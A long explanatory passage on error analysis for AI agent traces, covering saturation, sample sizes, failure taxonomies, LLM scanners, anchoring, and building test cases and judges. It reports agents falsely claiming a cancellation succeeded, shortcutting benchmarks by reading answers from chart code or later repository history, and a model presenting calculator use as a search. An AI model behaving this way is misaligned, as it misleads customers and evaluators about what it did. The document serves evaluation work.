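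Saturation also depends on how broad the categories are. If the manager had kept "repeats itself" as one failure mode, batch 4 would have added nothing, because that mode was already on the list. The team would have reached saturation after 40 traces without understanding its agent any better. The team should also wait until the definitions stop changing. It isn't finished yet, because the engineer's disagreements have just added two rules.

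Pitre and colleagues took random samples of different sizes from 3,211 failed debates and checked how much of the full taxonomy each sample contained. Fifty traces were enough to find all the broad categories, but they contained on average only 80.8% of the 26 most detailed labels. That share rose to 91.9% with 200 traces, 95.4% with 500 and 99.2% with 2,000. The last labels to appear were extremely rare, and one of them, sycophancy, applied to a single trace.

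The curve overstates how quickly the shop would find its failure modes. Every trace in it was a failure, but the shop's 100 traces produced only 44 notes. Models had also assigned the labels in advance, so the researchers measured how soon known labels turn up, not how soon a reader would recognise an unfamiliar problem. The full set contains 100% of the labels by construction, because a failure that never occurred in those 3,211 debates has no label.

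Guest, Namey and Chen (2020), in *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, raise that last objection against earlier interview studies, including one by Guest. Their alternative uses a fixed starting point. The researcher counts the themes in the first few interviews (the base), then the new themes in the next two or three (the run). If the number of new themes is at most 5% of the number in the base, or zero under the stricter version, the researcher can report saturation at that level.

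With the shop's first 40 traces as the base and 20 as the run, the method gives 0 new failure modes out of 4 after batch 3 and 1 out of 4, or 25%, after batch 4. With so few failure modes, the two thresholds are equivalent, because a single addition always exceeds 5%. The method wouldn't have prevented the early stop either, and Guest and colleagues acknowledge that meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee saturation. Its advantage is that a team has to state what it did, so a colleague can question a claim such as "No new failure modes in the last 20 traces, all of them complaints."

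### Is 100 traces enough?

Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 traces and continuing as long as the team is still learning. In another answer, they describe roughly 100 traces as a working pool and say nobody has to read them all in order if a model flags the informative ones. They present the number as a guardrail and don't derive it from anything.

Research on interviews suggests much smaller samples. According to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, most themes appear within 12 interviews when the interviewees are fairly similar, and saturation comes at around 12 to 20. In Guest's earlier study of 60 interviews with sex workers in West Africa, the first 12 contained 92% of the 114 themes.

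These figures don't transfer to traces. An interviewer can spend an hour asking one person about everything of interest, so a single interview may touch on dozens of themes. Most support sessions contain no failure, and the ones that fail usually do so in one or two ways. Guest and colleagues cite a calculation that if 55% of a population shares a theme, six random people have a 99% chance of including someone who mentions it. For a failure that affects 5% of sessions, the shop would need 90 random traces to have the same chance of seeing it at least once.

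Simulations in van Rijnsoever's *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (2017) support this explanation. He generated 1,100 artificial populations of 5,000 sources each, with between 1 and 101 codes (pieces of information to find), and counted how many sources a researcher would have to examine to see every code once. The average frequency of the codes affected that count much more than the number of codes did. With 101 codes that appeared, on average, in fewer than 10% of sources, random sampling generally took more than 1,000 sources. The shop's failure modes all occur at or below that frequency, though there are far fewer of them.

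Choosing sources deliberately reduced the number to about 46 in the same simulation. Targeting traces will also do better than random sampling, but probably by much less. The simulated scenario required each source to add at least one new code, and van Rijnsoever did not count sources that added none. That is reasonable for interviews, because a researcher can ask a few questions by phone before arranging one, but a reader usually has to read a trace to find out that it contains nothing new. Van Rijnsoever also found that the more efficient strategies left fewer repeated examples of each code.

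One example is rarely enough to define a failure mode well. Guest and colleagues cite a formula for the chance of seeing a theme at least twice. If 10% of people hold the theme, a random sample of 29 participants gives an 80% chance. For a failure in 5% of sessions, the same chance requires 59 traces, almost exactly the size of the shop's random group.

A sample of 100 sessions is a sensible default for finding the common failures of one fairly uniform product. It is too small for finding rare failures, whatever the last batch contained, and a team with several very different groups of customers needs more. The health education guide describes an alternative called information power, which sets the sample size by how broad the study's aim is, how specific the sample is, and how much each conversation reveals. On all these counts the shop needs a larger sample than a typical interview study,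 because it wants to know about anything that goes wrong and learns little from each session.

Some qualitative researchers reject counting altogether. In *To saturate or not to saturate?*, Braun and Clarke argue that researchers produce themes by interpreting the data rather than finding them there, so there is no fixed total to reach and the decision to stop is always a judgement. They also question the criteria in the saturation studies, such as whether one instance of a theme, or three, is enough to call it saturated.

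This objection applies to only part of error analysis. Every reader of the trace would agree on whether order 7316 is still "processing", but whether an answer without a tracking link counts as a failure depends on what the reader expects from good service. A stricter manager might have found eight failure modes in the same 100 traces. Saturation therefore means that the shop has stopped finding new problems that this manager would notice.

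Braun and Clarke also discuss a study of 25 interviews by Hennink and colleagues, which separated finding the codes from understanding them. The researchers had a stable list of codes after nine interviews. Understanding the rarer and more abstract ones took 16 to 24 interviews, and for some of these even 25 were not enough. Similarly, five traces show that the shop's agent gets the return window wrong, but not whether this happens mainly with sale items, gifts or orders from abroad. The manager can stop looking for new failure modes and still collect more examples of this one.

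### Ready-made lists

A team could skip much of this work by adopting a published taxonomy. One of the best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Mert Cemri and colleagues built in 2025 using grounded theory. Six expert annotators read more than 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from seven open-source multi-agent systems. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's specification and design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work or ending the task. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, though 15 traces is a small test.

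The taxonomy that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 is broader, with 65 types of failure. They derived it from 397 failure records in research papers and refined it using 1,196 failures from 229 GitHub repositories. Of the 65 types, 34 concern the agent's own behaviour, 22 concern outside conditions such as an unavailable service, and 9 concern both. They then froze the list and tested it on 69 failures from newer papers, all but one of which fitted an existing type.

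That is good coverage, but broad categories make it easier to achieve. The list includes general types for failures whose details are unclear, and one of these covers 6.4% of the GitHub records. A failure can also fit a type that isn't very useful. Under the rules, the desk lamp session could be labeled either "External API/Tool Failure" or mixed. Neither label records that the agent gave a customer false information about an order, which is what the shop needs to test for.

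It can be hard to decide whether a failure fits a given list. Li and colleagues matched their 65 types with MAST's 14 and concluded that 63% of the GitHub failures had no counterpart in MAST. When they inspected 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, while the type-by-type matching had implied 33. The two methods agreed on 36 of the 50, which works out to a kappa of only about 0.32. MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, but these don't help a shop with a single support agent. AdaMAST, which generates taxonomies automatically, also produced different lists for different domains.

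A team can't assume that its own failures will follow the same frequencies. Failures of outside services and tools make up 26.3% of the GitHub records but 2.8% of those from research papers, while planning failures make up 0.7% and 8.1% respectively. Li and colleagues warn that these figures reflect what people report in each place, not how often agents fail in use.

Readers who start from a published list also tend to look for what is on it. Such a list is still useful, especially for failures that a small sample will miss. Nobody at the shop has seen a refund go to the wrong card, and they probably won't see one in another 100 traces, but a list based on more than a thousand failures from other products may prompt someone to think of it. The manager can get this benefit without the bias by finishing the shop's own list before going through the 65 types. For each type that is missing from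 the shop's list but could affect the shop's agent, the manager asks whether any of the 100 traces could have shown it. For example, one of Li and colleagues' types is badly formatted input. If no customer in the batch typed an order number with a space or a missing digit, the team can search the other 3,900 sessions for customers who did.

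## How much of the work a language model can do

The shop's service manager has read 100 of the month's 4,000 sessions. A language model could read the other 3,900 within hours. Teams divide the work between people and models in roughly three ways: a person reads traces while a model fetches and sorts them, a person asks a question and a model scans thousands of traces for the answer, or a model does everything from the first note to the finished taxonomy.

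### A person reads and a model assists

hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) keeps the model waiting until a person has written notes on 30 to 50 traces. The model can then propose groupings, suggest which failure modes apply to a new trace, and look for patterns in the labels, such as complaints about lag that triple at peak hours. People keep the first reading, the check on the groupings, the labels for testing judges, and the search for root causes.

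The model's share of the work has grown since then. In the September 2026 revision of their advice, Husain and Shankar tell readers to annotate at least 30 traces before looking at an agent's suggestions. The agent then searches the remaining traces for likely instances of the failures in those notes. The reader accepts or rejects each suggestion, and the process continues until saturation.

Husain and Shankar give no measurement to support the number 30. A failure that affects 10% of sessions has a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 random traces. The chance is 79% for a failure in 5% of sessions and 26% for one in 1%. Thirty random traces will therefore mostly show the reader the most common failures. The real first batch may include more unusual sessions, because the agent picks it from clusters.

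This routine is available as Error Discovery, one of several "skills" (written instructions that a coding agent loads and follows) that Husain and Shankar published in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026). The instructions themselves, ai-evals-course's *error-discovery* (2026), restrict the skill to interactive sessions and divide the work into five phases:

1. The agent studies the dataset.
2. It designs a review page to suit the data.
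3. It builds the page.
4. It selects a varied first sample.
5. The person reads traces and writes notes on the page, while the agent organises the notes and picks what to show next.

The last phase uses active learning, in which a system selects the examples that would be most useful for its next update and a person labels them. Husain and Shankar describe a demonstration by Shankar in which the coding agent monitors the file where the review page saves labels. When a label arrives, the agent updates the taxonomy and looks for similar cases or different failures. It also checks earlier records for each new pattern, according to Husain's *Automating Error Analysis* (2026).

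At the shop, the coding agent would use the note about the desk lamp to go back through the traces the manager had already read and look for other cancellations that the support agent confirmed after a failed call. The manager did this by hand in the second pass. The coding agent might then show a session with a differently worded confirmation, which would help settle the definition, or a refund unlike any seen so far, which might add a failure mode.

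If the agent makes a wrong suggestion, the reader loses only the time it takes to reject it. The greater risk is that the agent keeps finding more of what the reader has already described, so every batch still needs some random traces, and only those can be used to estimate failure rates. Husain says the skill removes much of the friction of annotating, but nobody has published a comparison of how many failures are found with the skill and by ordinary reading.

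### A person asks and a model scans

Docent and Inspect Scout are tools for people who already have a question. Kapoor and colleagues used Docent, introduced in 2025, to search the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and found the leaked test tasks that way. Meridian Labs developed Inspect Scout with the UK AI Security Institute. It is an open-source library for building and running scanners, the automated checks in the seven-step guide by Dubois and colleagues.

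*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) tested four Inspect Scout scanners. Each scanner checked for one fault in a benchmark: an answer the agent could reach without doing the task, an unclear answer format, a task open to guessing, or a broken tool. Two of the researchers work at the UK institute that helped develop Inspect Scout.

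Five people graded 770 traces on a scale from 0 (no evidence of a fault) to 3 (a fault that affects the result), and the researchers used the graded traces to improve the scanners' prompts. Real faults were so rare that the researchers also planted some. They then froze the prompts, ran the scanners on new traces, and had people grade 742 of those. A grade of 2 or more counted as a flag.

Each pair below gives the true positive rate, then the true negative rate. The last column is derived from the study's F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with the share of flags that were correct.

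| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either model | Share of those flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within reach | 70%, 84% | 42%, 95% | 75%, 80% | about 36% |
| Unclear answer format | 25%, 97% | 45%, 89% | 61%, 87% | about 30% |
| Open to guessing | 93%, 86% | 44%, 94% | 93%, 83% | about 59% |
| Broken tool | 74%, 89% | 17%, 92% | 78%, 83% | about 15% |

These are rough estimates because the traces contained few real faults. The 95% interval around GPT-5.4's 74% for broken tools runs from 42% to 100%.

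Suppose the shop had a scanner as good as the combined one in the first row, and used it to look for wrong return windows, which affect about 5% of sessions. Of the 200 affected sessions in a month, it would flag 150 and miss 50. It would also flag 760 of the other 3,800, so someone would have to read 910 sessions to confirm 150 failures. That is still far fewer than all 4,000, but counting every flag as a failure would put the failure rate at about 23% instead of 5%.

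The scanners found real faults. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, some agents read the answer in the code that draws a chart instead of running the analysis. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, some agents looked up the fix a human had written in the project's later history. Mohl and colleagues report that their reviewers would have found some of the faults difficult or impossible to identify without help.

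They also calculated how many traces a team must check, without finding a fault, to rule out one that affects 5% of traces. A person who catches 80% of faults needs about 75 traces, and a scanner that catches half needs about 120. These figures come from the earlier formula for random samples, with the failure rate multiplied by the chance of catching a failure. For the scanner, (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)^120 is just under 5%. Since scanning is cheap, a team can make up for a weak scanner by running it on more traces, but only if the scanner's misses are random. If it never recognises "that's all taken care of" as a claim that an order is cancelled, it will miss that wording wherever it appears in the 4,000 sessions.

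Measuring the scanner takes more work. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed faults for a useful estimate of its true positive rate. If a fault affects 10% of traces, a person has to read about 1,000 traces to find that many.

### AutoTraceGT: a model does everything

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, automate the whole procedure, including the decision to stop. Their system, AutoTraceGT, draws 30 traces at random in each round:

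1. An open-coding agent reads each trace in chunks of 50 messages. It writes labels of two to five words, each with the steps it covers and a short quotation as evidence.
2. An axial-coding agent groups the round's labels into categories, defines them, and notes how they relate to one another.
3. A manager agent compares these categories with the list from earlier rounds. It adds, merges, splits or flags each one, and prefers to merge when a match exists.
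4. The rounds end when additions make up less than 20% of the manager's actions twice in a row. A final agent then writes an explanation of why the traces fail.

The stopping rule lets the system finish while it is still finding new categories. In 12 runs on coding traces, adding new categories made up a median of 5.6% and a maximum of 16.7% of the actions in the last round. With one of the models, a stricter threshold of 10% took seven more rounds on average. The length of the list also depends on the manager's instructions. When Lu and colleagues removed the preference for merging in one test, they got 26 categories instead of 20.

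A run on the customer-service traces of τ-bench ended after three rounds, which covered about 90 traces. A random sample of that size has a 40% chance of containing no example of a failure that affects 1% of sessions.

That run cost $0.74 with GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues compare this with $3.33 per trace for a person who takes eight minutes and earns $25 an hour. At the 30 seconds that Husain allows for a short trace, the person would cost about 21 cents per trace, still far more than the model costs per trace.

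The test of AutoTraceGT's categories used 200 failed runs for which experts had already built failure taxonomies. The runs came from ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home), GAIA (questions for a general assistant) and WebShop (online shopping). GPT-5-mini built AutoTraceGT's lists of categories, and GPT-5 decided which categories matched the experts'. For comparison, GPT-5-mini also built a list in a single pass, from as many traces as it could take in at once.

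| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (human failure modes that AutoTraceGT found) | 75.0% | 73.7% | 90.9% |
| Precision (AutoTraceGT's categories that match a human one) | 60.0% | 63.2% | 88.9% |
| Traces whose human explanation matches one of its categories | 82.4% | 58.0% | 87.9% |
| Recall of the single pass | 60.0% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Precision of the single pass | 70.0% | 41.7% | 70.0% |

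Working in rounds clearly improved recall, but the exact figures are harder to interpret. The paper lists 15, 11 and 10 human-identified failure modes, and none of the three recall percentages corresponds to a whole number of them.

GPT-5 was a fairly reliable grader. Two graduate students judged 100 pairs of categories without seeing its decisions, and their agreement with it (Cohen's kappa of 0.66 and 0.76) was close to their agreement with each other (0.74). When both students disagreed with GPT-5, it had usually rejected a match they accepted, so the true recall may be slightly higher than measured.

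The low precision is also less of a problem than it looks, because a category with no human counterpart may be a failure the experts overlooked. The students reviewed all 17 such categories, considered every one a real behaviour, and agreed that 14 were related to failure.

The main limitation for a shop is that all 200 traces had failed. The shop doesn't know which of its sessions failed, so a model would first have to detect that the desk lamp session had failed.

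Lu and colleagues also used traces that included successes, and tried to predict each outcome from the first half of the trace. On τ-bench, AutoTraceGT's categories predicted failure less well than categories from a simple prompt with a few examples, for all four models they tried. On web browsing and coding, AutoTraceGT's categories did better in seven of eight comparisons. AutoTraceGT also found that web agents were much more likely to fail if they clicked something and declared the task complete without checking, which resembles the desk lamp failure.

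### AdaMAST and its agreement gate

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues argue that no fixed list, including Cemri's own MAST, can name failures that depend on roles or subject matter its makers never saw. Their method, AdaMAST, also builds a taxonomy from a system's own traces, but it accepts the taxonomy only if four models apply it consistently.

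AdaMAST has four phases. In the analysis phase, models extract the subject area, the agents' roles and recurring behaviour from the traces. The curation phase proposes failure modes for the whole system, for particular roles and for the subject area. The consolidation phase removes duplicates and anything without evidence.

In the last phase, the agreement gate, four model annotators look for errors in the same five held-out traces, pool what they found, and assign failure modes from the list. AdaMAST accepts the list if the average kappa between pairs of annotators is at least 0.75 and the list covers enough of the errors. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels failure modes and tries again on five more traces, for up to five rounds.

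Cemri and colleagues point out that passing the gate shows only that annotators can apply the list consistently, not that the list is correct. Four models that had not seen the order's status could agree perfectly that the desk lamp session went well. The gate is also easier to pass than the test with the shop's manager and engineer, because the annotators discuss the errors first and the kappa measures agreement only on broad areas of failure.

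A test of AdaMAST against people used TRAIL, a benchmark of agent traces with errors marked by experts. Four software engineers labelled 117 of its traces using 20 handwritten categories. A panel of models then labelled the same traces twice, once with those 20 categories and once with a list that AdaMAST built from TRAIL's traces. The panel's agreement with the experts was 0.516 using the experts' own categories and 0.682 using AdaMAST's.

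This is a good result but slightly odd, because the experts had used the list that did worse. Definitions written by a model may be easier for models to apply. The figures again cover only broad areas of failure, so the models might not choose the same specific failure mode as an expert.

AdaMAST's lists of failure modes differed greatly between domains. Across six domains, two lists shared on average only 14% of the failure modes that appeared in either. When Cemri and colleagues mapped the lists onto general families of failure, the overlap rose to 50%. Some of the difference could come from chance variation between runs, but Lu and colleagues' repeated runs suggest most of it does not. Using a different measure of similarity, they found a median of 0.93 between lists from the same dataset and model and 0.79 between lists from different ones.

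A tailored list may add little over a general one. Cemri and colleagues had a coding agent check its own work on 50 software tasks. It solved 25 tasks without the extra checks, 30 when it reflected in free text, 34 with MAST as a checklist and 35 with AdaMAST's tailored list. Another coding agent's success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.3% with MAST and to 70.7% with AdaMAST.

### Finding the error in a trace

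In 2025, models were bad at locating errors. In the original TRAIL study, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% at identifying errors together with their locations. In the study that introduced Who&When, the best method identified the responsible agent in about 54% of failed runs and the exact step in about 14%.

Those scores are out of date. On Who&When, Deng and colleagues' DeFA method finds the exact step in 52.7% of runs. The kappas on TRAIL measure agreement on the types of failure, not their locations, so they can't be compared with the earlier 11%.

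A language model locates errors more reliably than it explains them. Atla, which sells evaluation software, reports tests on about 50 failed τ-bench traces in *What works (and what doesn’t) when automating error analysis* (2025). People agreed with 88.5% of the locations the model flagged but only 64.3% of its written criticisms. If the shop used such criticisms for axial coding, more than a third of them might be wrong about what happened.

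Atla also asked a model to tell failed traces from successful ones. The model caught 55% of the failures when it read each trace all at once, and 72% when it also had notes on the individual steps. Atla does not report how many successful traces the model wrongly marked as failed, and it had tuned the model that wrote the notes to flag too much rather than too little.

### Vague groupings

Models tend to produce groups that are too broad to act on. In an example from hamel.dev, a model puts complaints about "lag" under "performance issues", so the team never sees that slow responses are a recurring complaint. Another model might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as login issues, although they need different fixes.

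Atla saw the same problem when it gave a model a large number of notes in one prompt and got groups such as "inappropriate handoffs". When Atla instead clustered the notes by their embeddings and had a model describe each cluster, it got two groups that were more useful: handing over to an agent that didn't exist, and failing to hand over to support. The clustered version scored 87.5% for specificity, compared with 54.7% for the single prompt. A model did the scoring, and in a comparison with people it had caught only about 71% of the relevant cases.

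AutoTraceGT's groups are sometimes more specific than human ones. On WebShop, it made a separate group for agents that kept switching between turning pages and restarting the search, a behavior the experts had filed under "inefficient plan". But it named this group "mode oscillation without synthesis", which would mean nothing to a shop's engineer. The open-coding prompt encourages such names because it tells the model to reject any label that could serve as a caption for the log. Langfuse's advice to name a category after what broke is much better for a product team.

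The preference for merging can also make a group too broad. In one run, a category called "edit application errors" grew from 9 examples to 84 as the manager agent merged other proposals into it. It came to include edits to the wrong file, duplicated code and broken syntax. A syntax checker would catch the broken syntax but not necessarily the other errors. AutoTraceGT records a reason for every merge, so a person could find this group and split it. The objection applies most to a list made in one pass that nobody reviews.

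Groupings can also change from month to month. Atla found that clustering new traces from scratch made the old failure modes impossible to track. It now matches each new cluster with the old one that shares the most members. A small team could more easily keep its existing definitions and ask the model only to find the notes that don't fit them.

### Missing product knowledge

The scanners of Mohl and colleagues often failed because they lacked information about the benchmark's purpose. In CORE-Bench, they reported missing Python packages as a fault, although installing the packages is part of the task. In CVE-Bench, the task is to exploit security holes, and the scanners flagged almost every trace because the agents were looking for information they weren't supposed to have. A similar lack of information would lead a model to approve the virtual tour that Nurture Boss's assistant booked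 at a property with no virtual tours.

A team can give the model some of this knowledge. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a model caught far more ignored requirements once it had the list of requirements. The shop should give the model its return policy, a description of each tool, and the order's status at the end of the session. The order's status would show the desk lamp failure directly, so the model wouldn't have to infer it.

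But the team can only supply what it thinks to write down. Suppose the service manager knows that customers who buy gifts often don't have the order number, but nobody has written it down. A model may then not flag it as an error when the agent asks for the number a third time. AdaMAST's agreement gate wouldn't help, because all four annotators would lack the same fact.

### Anchoring

People who see a model's verdict before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. None of these studies measured how strongly anchoring affects people who read traces, but it may have influenced some of their results.

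When Mohl and colleagues tested their final scanners, the human graders could see the scanners' output, which may have made the scanners look more accurate than they were. Graders in the earlier round could not see the output, but they mostly worked on different benchmarks, so comparing the two rounds would not show whether seeing it had this effect.

The two students in Lu and colleagues' study accepted all 17 of the model's extra categories, but they saw its definitions, memos and selected evidence when they did so. When they matched pairs of categories without seeing GPT-5's decisions, one disagreed with GPT-5 on 17 of 100 pairs and the other on 12. The tasks were different, and the 17 extra categories may all have been good, but the students' approval would be stronger evidence if they had written their own notes first.

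Tools can encourage anchoring by the order in which they present information. In September 2026, Husain tested Anthropic's new evaluation plugin for Claude Code on conversations with an apartment leasing assistant. Before he had reviewed any conversations, the plugin suggested several possible failures and prompted him to choose one. He accepted its recommendation about call transfers because he thought typical users would. Later, it showed him totals and the question "Would you have scored any case differently?" He could not answer without seeing the conversations.

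Husain was nevertheless impressed by what the plugin found, including problems with human handoffs and formatting that other automatic tools had missed. He would have preferred to see its suggestions after exploring the data. The plugin's author has said he will update it in response.

Reading 30 traces first gives the reader some opinions of their own, but the effect may wear off. By the eightieth trace, the agent may have chosen most of the traces the reader has seen recently and written the headings they are grouped under. Besides hiding suggestions until the reader saves a note, the team can occasionally have the reader go through a few random traces without looking at the taxonomy.

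### Checking a model against 50 traces

A team can find out how well a model reads its own product's traces by comparing it with a person on 50 of them. The traces must be random and new to both the person and the model. They also can't have contributed to the model's instructions or to its list of failure modes. At the shop, the work would go like this:

1. The manager reads the 50 traces, marks each one pass or fail, and writes notes, without seeing anything from the model.
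2. The model does the same, using the same policy documents and order records.
3. Someone puts both sets of notes into the same format and removes any sign of who wrote them.
4. The engineer checks every note against the trace and decides whether it describes a real failure.
5. The team counts the real failures that only the manager found, those that only the model found, and the model's false alarms.

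Step 3 hides the authorship because the engineer may otherwise trust the manager more than the model, or the other way round. The manager's notes can't be treated as the correct answers, because the manager will have missed some real failures that the model reported.

At the failure rate in the shop's random group, 50 traces would contain about 15 failures. If the model found 12 of them, its true positive rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 93%. A sample this size is enough to identify a model that misses most failures, but not to choose between two decent ones. Collecting the 100 confirmed failures that Mohl and colleagues wanted would take more than 300 traces.

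Even if the model missed no failures in the sample, it could still miss a failure in up to 6% of all sessions, or 240 a month, by the rule of three. Both readers may also have overlooked the same failure.

Reading the missed cases closely shows the team what to change. If the model missed the wrong return windows, it may need a clearer copy of the policy. If it noted the false cancellations but filed them under "communication problems", the team can use its notes but not its groupings. If it passed a session in which the agent refunded the wrong person, the manager should keep reading refund sessions by hand, even if the model does well on average. After changing the model's instructions, the team needs 50 new traces to test them, because it wrote the changes knowing the answers to the first 50.

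## Turning failure modes into fixes, test sets and judges

The shop's team has identified five failure modes and has a rough idea of how common and harmful each one is. Building a judge for every mode would take up to a thousand expert labels, and an hour's work on the agent would fix some of the problems. Langfuse's *Error analysis* offers three options for each category: fix the prompt or the code, build an evaluator that catches the failure in future traces, or monitor it for now. *AI Evals* recommends fixing failures first and building automated evaluators only for those that persist. Many teams discover that their model ignores a preference nobody wrote into its instructions, such as one for short answers.

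### Fix, check, judge or watch

In the invented example, the agent can't give customers a tracking link because `find_order` returns an order's status but no link. The obvious fix is to add the link to the tool's result. A one-line test can then check that answers about shipped orders contain it.

If a failure has no obvious fix, or the fix might not last, the team should ask whether a code check can detect it, because a code check takes far less effort than a judge. A judge is worth building when no code check can detect the failure, the failure is common or harmful, and the team expects to make several attempts at fixing it. If the team expects to make only one attempt, reading another batch of traces afterwards would take less effort.

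| Failure mode | Fix | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a cancellation before the tool confirms it | Add a rule for failed tools, and have the harness look up the order after a timeout | Code check on the order's status |
| Asks for information already given | Tell the agent to reread the conversation before asking | Judge, if the failure persists |
| Omits the tracking link | Add the link to the tool's result | One code test |
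| States the wrong return window | Have a tool return the last return date for each order | Code comparison with the known date, in test cases |
| Repeats a failed lookup | None yet | Watch: count identical tool calls |

The code check for the first mode flags any session in which the agent called `cancel_order` but the order's final status is not "cancelled". It would flag the desk lamp session and also a session in which the agent honestly reported the timeout, but the shop would want to know about that order anyway. It would miss the boundary case in the definition, where the agent announces the cancellation too early and the call then succeeds. The team can leave such cases to its regular reading of sessions.

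The harness could run the same status check before the agent's message goes out. *AI Evals* calls a check in this position a guardrail. A guardrail can block or replace a message, so it has to be fast and very rarely wrong. A status lookup meets both conditions, but a judge that wrongly flags one good session in twenty makes too many mistakes for this use.

Repeated lookups are fairly rare, and so far they have mainly wasted time and money. The team can easily count them from the logs and look again if the number rises. Nobody at the shop has seen a refund go to the wrong card, but that failure would be harmful enough to deserve a code check. *AI Evals* advises deliberately triggering a hypothetical failure at least once before writing a check for it.

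### Turning traces into test cases

A trace records what one version of the agent did on one occasion. To test a new version, the team needs a case it can run again, with a starting message or conversation, a known database, tools that behave in a known way, and a check on the result.

Each test case should be the simplest one that still fails. If a shopping bot still gives the wrong return policy when asked a single question about one product, as in an example from *AI Evals*, the team can test that question alone. The team could also write a similar question for a sale item, another for a gift and another for an order from abroad. The desk lamp case also needs its test account and forced timeout.

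The repeated question can't be reduced to one message because it depends on what the customer said earlier. For these failures, *AI Evals* suggests "N-1 testing", in which the agent receives a real conversation up to the turn before the failure and writes the next turn. If a customer gave the order number at the start and the agent asked for it again in its third message, the test case would stop just before that third message. The customer's messages are then real, whereas a simulated customer's would be tidier. But the test covers only one turn, because the customer's actual next reply answered a different message.

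OpenAI uses the same technique on a much larger scale to predict how a new model will behave after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the next response. Across several releases, the predicted rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though a few were much further off. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that one behaviour, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search, was 21 times as common after GPT-5.4's release as predicted.

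They traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the replay and the real environment, and less to changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The shop should therefore take particular care with the tools when it replays a conversation. By the time anyone replays the desk lamp session, order 7316 may have been delivered, and a replay connected to the live system could cancel somebody's order. The test database needs to match the state of the shop at the point in the conversation where the replay starts. For coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools. When this model could consult the original session, the code repository and a store of past tool results, a separate model could barely distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones.

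Anthropic suggests checking that two experts independently reach the same verdict on each test case and that at least one known solution passes it. It also suggests that a case is probably broken if a strong model fails it on every one of many attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%.

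Anthropic also recommends testing both when a behaviour should occur and when it shouldn't. If a team tests only for repeated questions, an agent that never asks anything twice could get a perfect score. The shop also needs test cases where the agent should ask again, such as when the customer's order number is missing a digit.

A test should usually check the agent's result rather than the steps it took, except for steps the shop's rules require, such as asking for confirmation.

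The test set should cover every important workflow as well as every known failure. If the agent has never mishandled a return, a set built only from failures contains no returns, and a change to the instructions could break return handling without anyone noticing. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 cases a good start, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Husain and Shankar say such sets often grow to 100 or more.

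The team should run each case more than once. An agent that fails a case one time in ten will pass a single run 90% of the time but has a 59% chance of passing all five runs if the case is run five times (0.9^5). Each run should also start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the code history left by earlier attempts.

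### Building the judge

Suppose the manager tells the agent to reread the conversation before asking for anything, and the next batch of traces still contains repeated questions. No simple rule can detect them, because the agent may ask for "your order number" or "which purchase this is about", and the customer may have answered earlier with a number, a link or a description of the lamp.

The judge's prompt contains the definition of this one failure mode with its boundary cases, a few labelled examples and a request for pass or fail. According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch many kinds of error. Anthropic also uses a separate judge for each dimension, and lets the judge return "Unknown" when there isn't enough evidence, which reduces invented verdicts. The shop could send the "Unknown" sessions to the manager, but it would have to handle them the same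 way when it measures the judge.

The judge should receive only the parts of the trace that bear on its question, because irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse. A judge for repeated questions needs the customer's and the agent's messages. It might also need the results of `find_order`, since asking again is reasonable when the number matched no order. The team can test what the judge needs by removing one kind of information at a time and comparing the verdicts with the manager's labels. *AI Evals* recommends starting with a very capable model and then trying cheaper ones. Using the same model for the judge and the agent is usually fine if the judge agrees with people, even though research shows that models can be biased towards their own outputs.

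Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 expert labels for each failure mode. They would use 10–20% as possible examples for the prompt, 40–45% for development and the rest for a final test, with 30 to 50 passes and as many failures in each of the last two sets. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) recommends a similar split of 20%, 40% and 40%. With 200 labels, the shop would have:

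| Set | Failing traces | Passing traces | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples | 20 | 20 | A few clear cases go into the judge's prompt |
| Development | 40 | 40 | The team studies disagreements and revises the prompt |
| Final test | 40 | 40 | The team runs the finished judge once |

Revising a judge against the development traces fits it to them, even if none of them appears in its prompt, so the final test needs fresh traces. Under skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions for coding agents adapted from Husain's, the team keeps revising the judge until its true positive and true negative rates both exceed 90% on the development set.

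When the judge disagrees with the manager, the judge's prompt may be vague, the judge may lack information, or the manager's label may be wrong. *AI Evals* advises reading several disagreements before using software that rewrites prompts, because new wording can't correct a bad label or supply a missing tool result.

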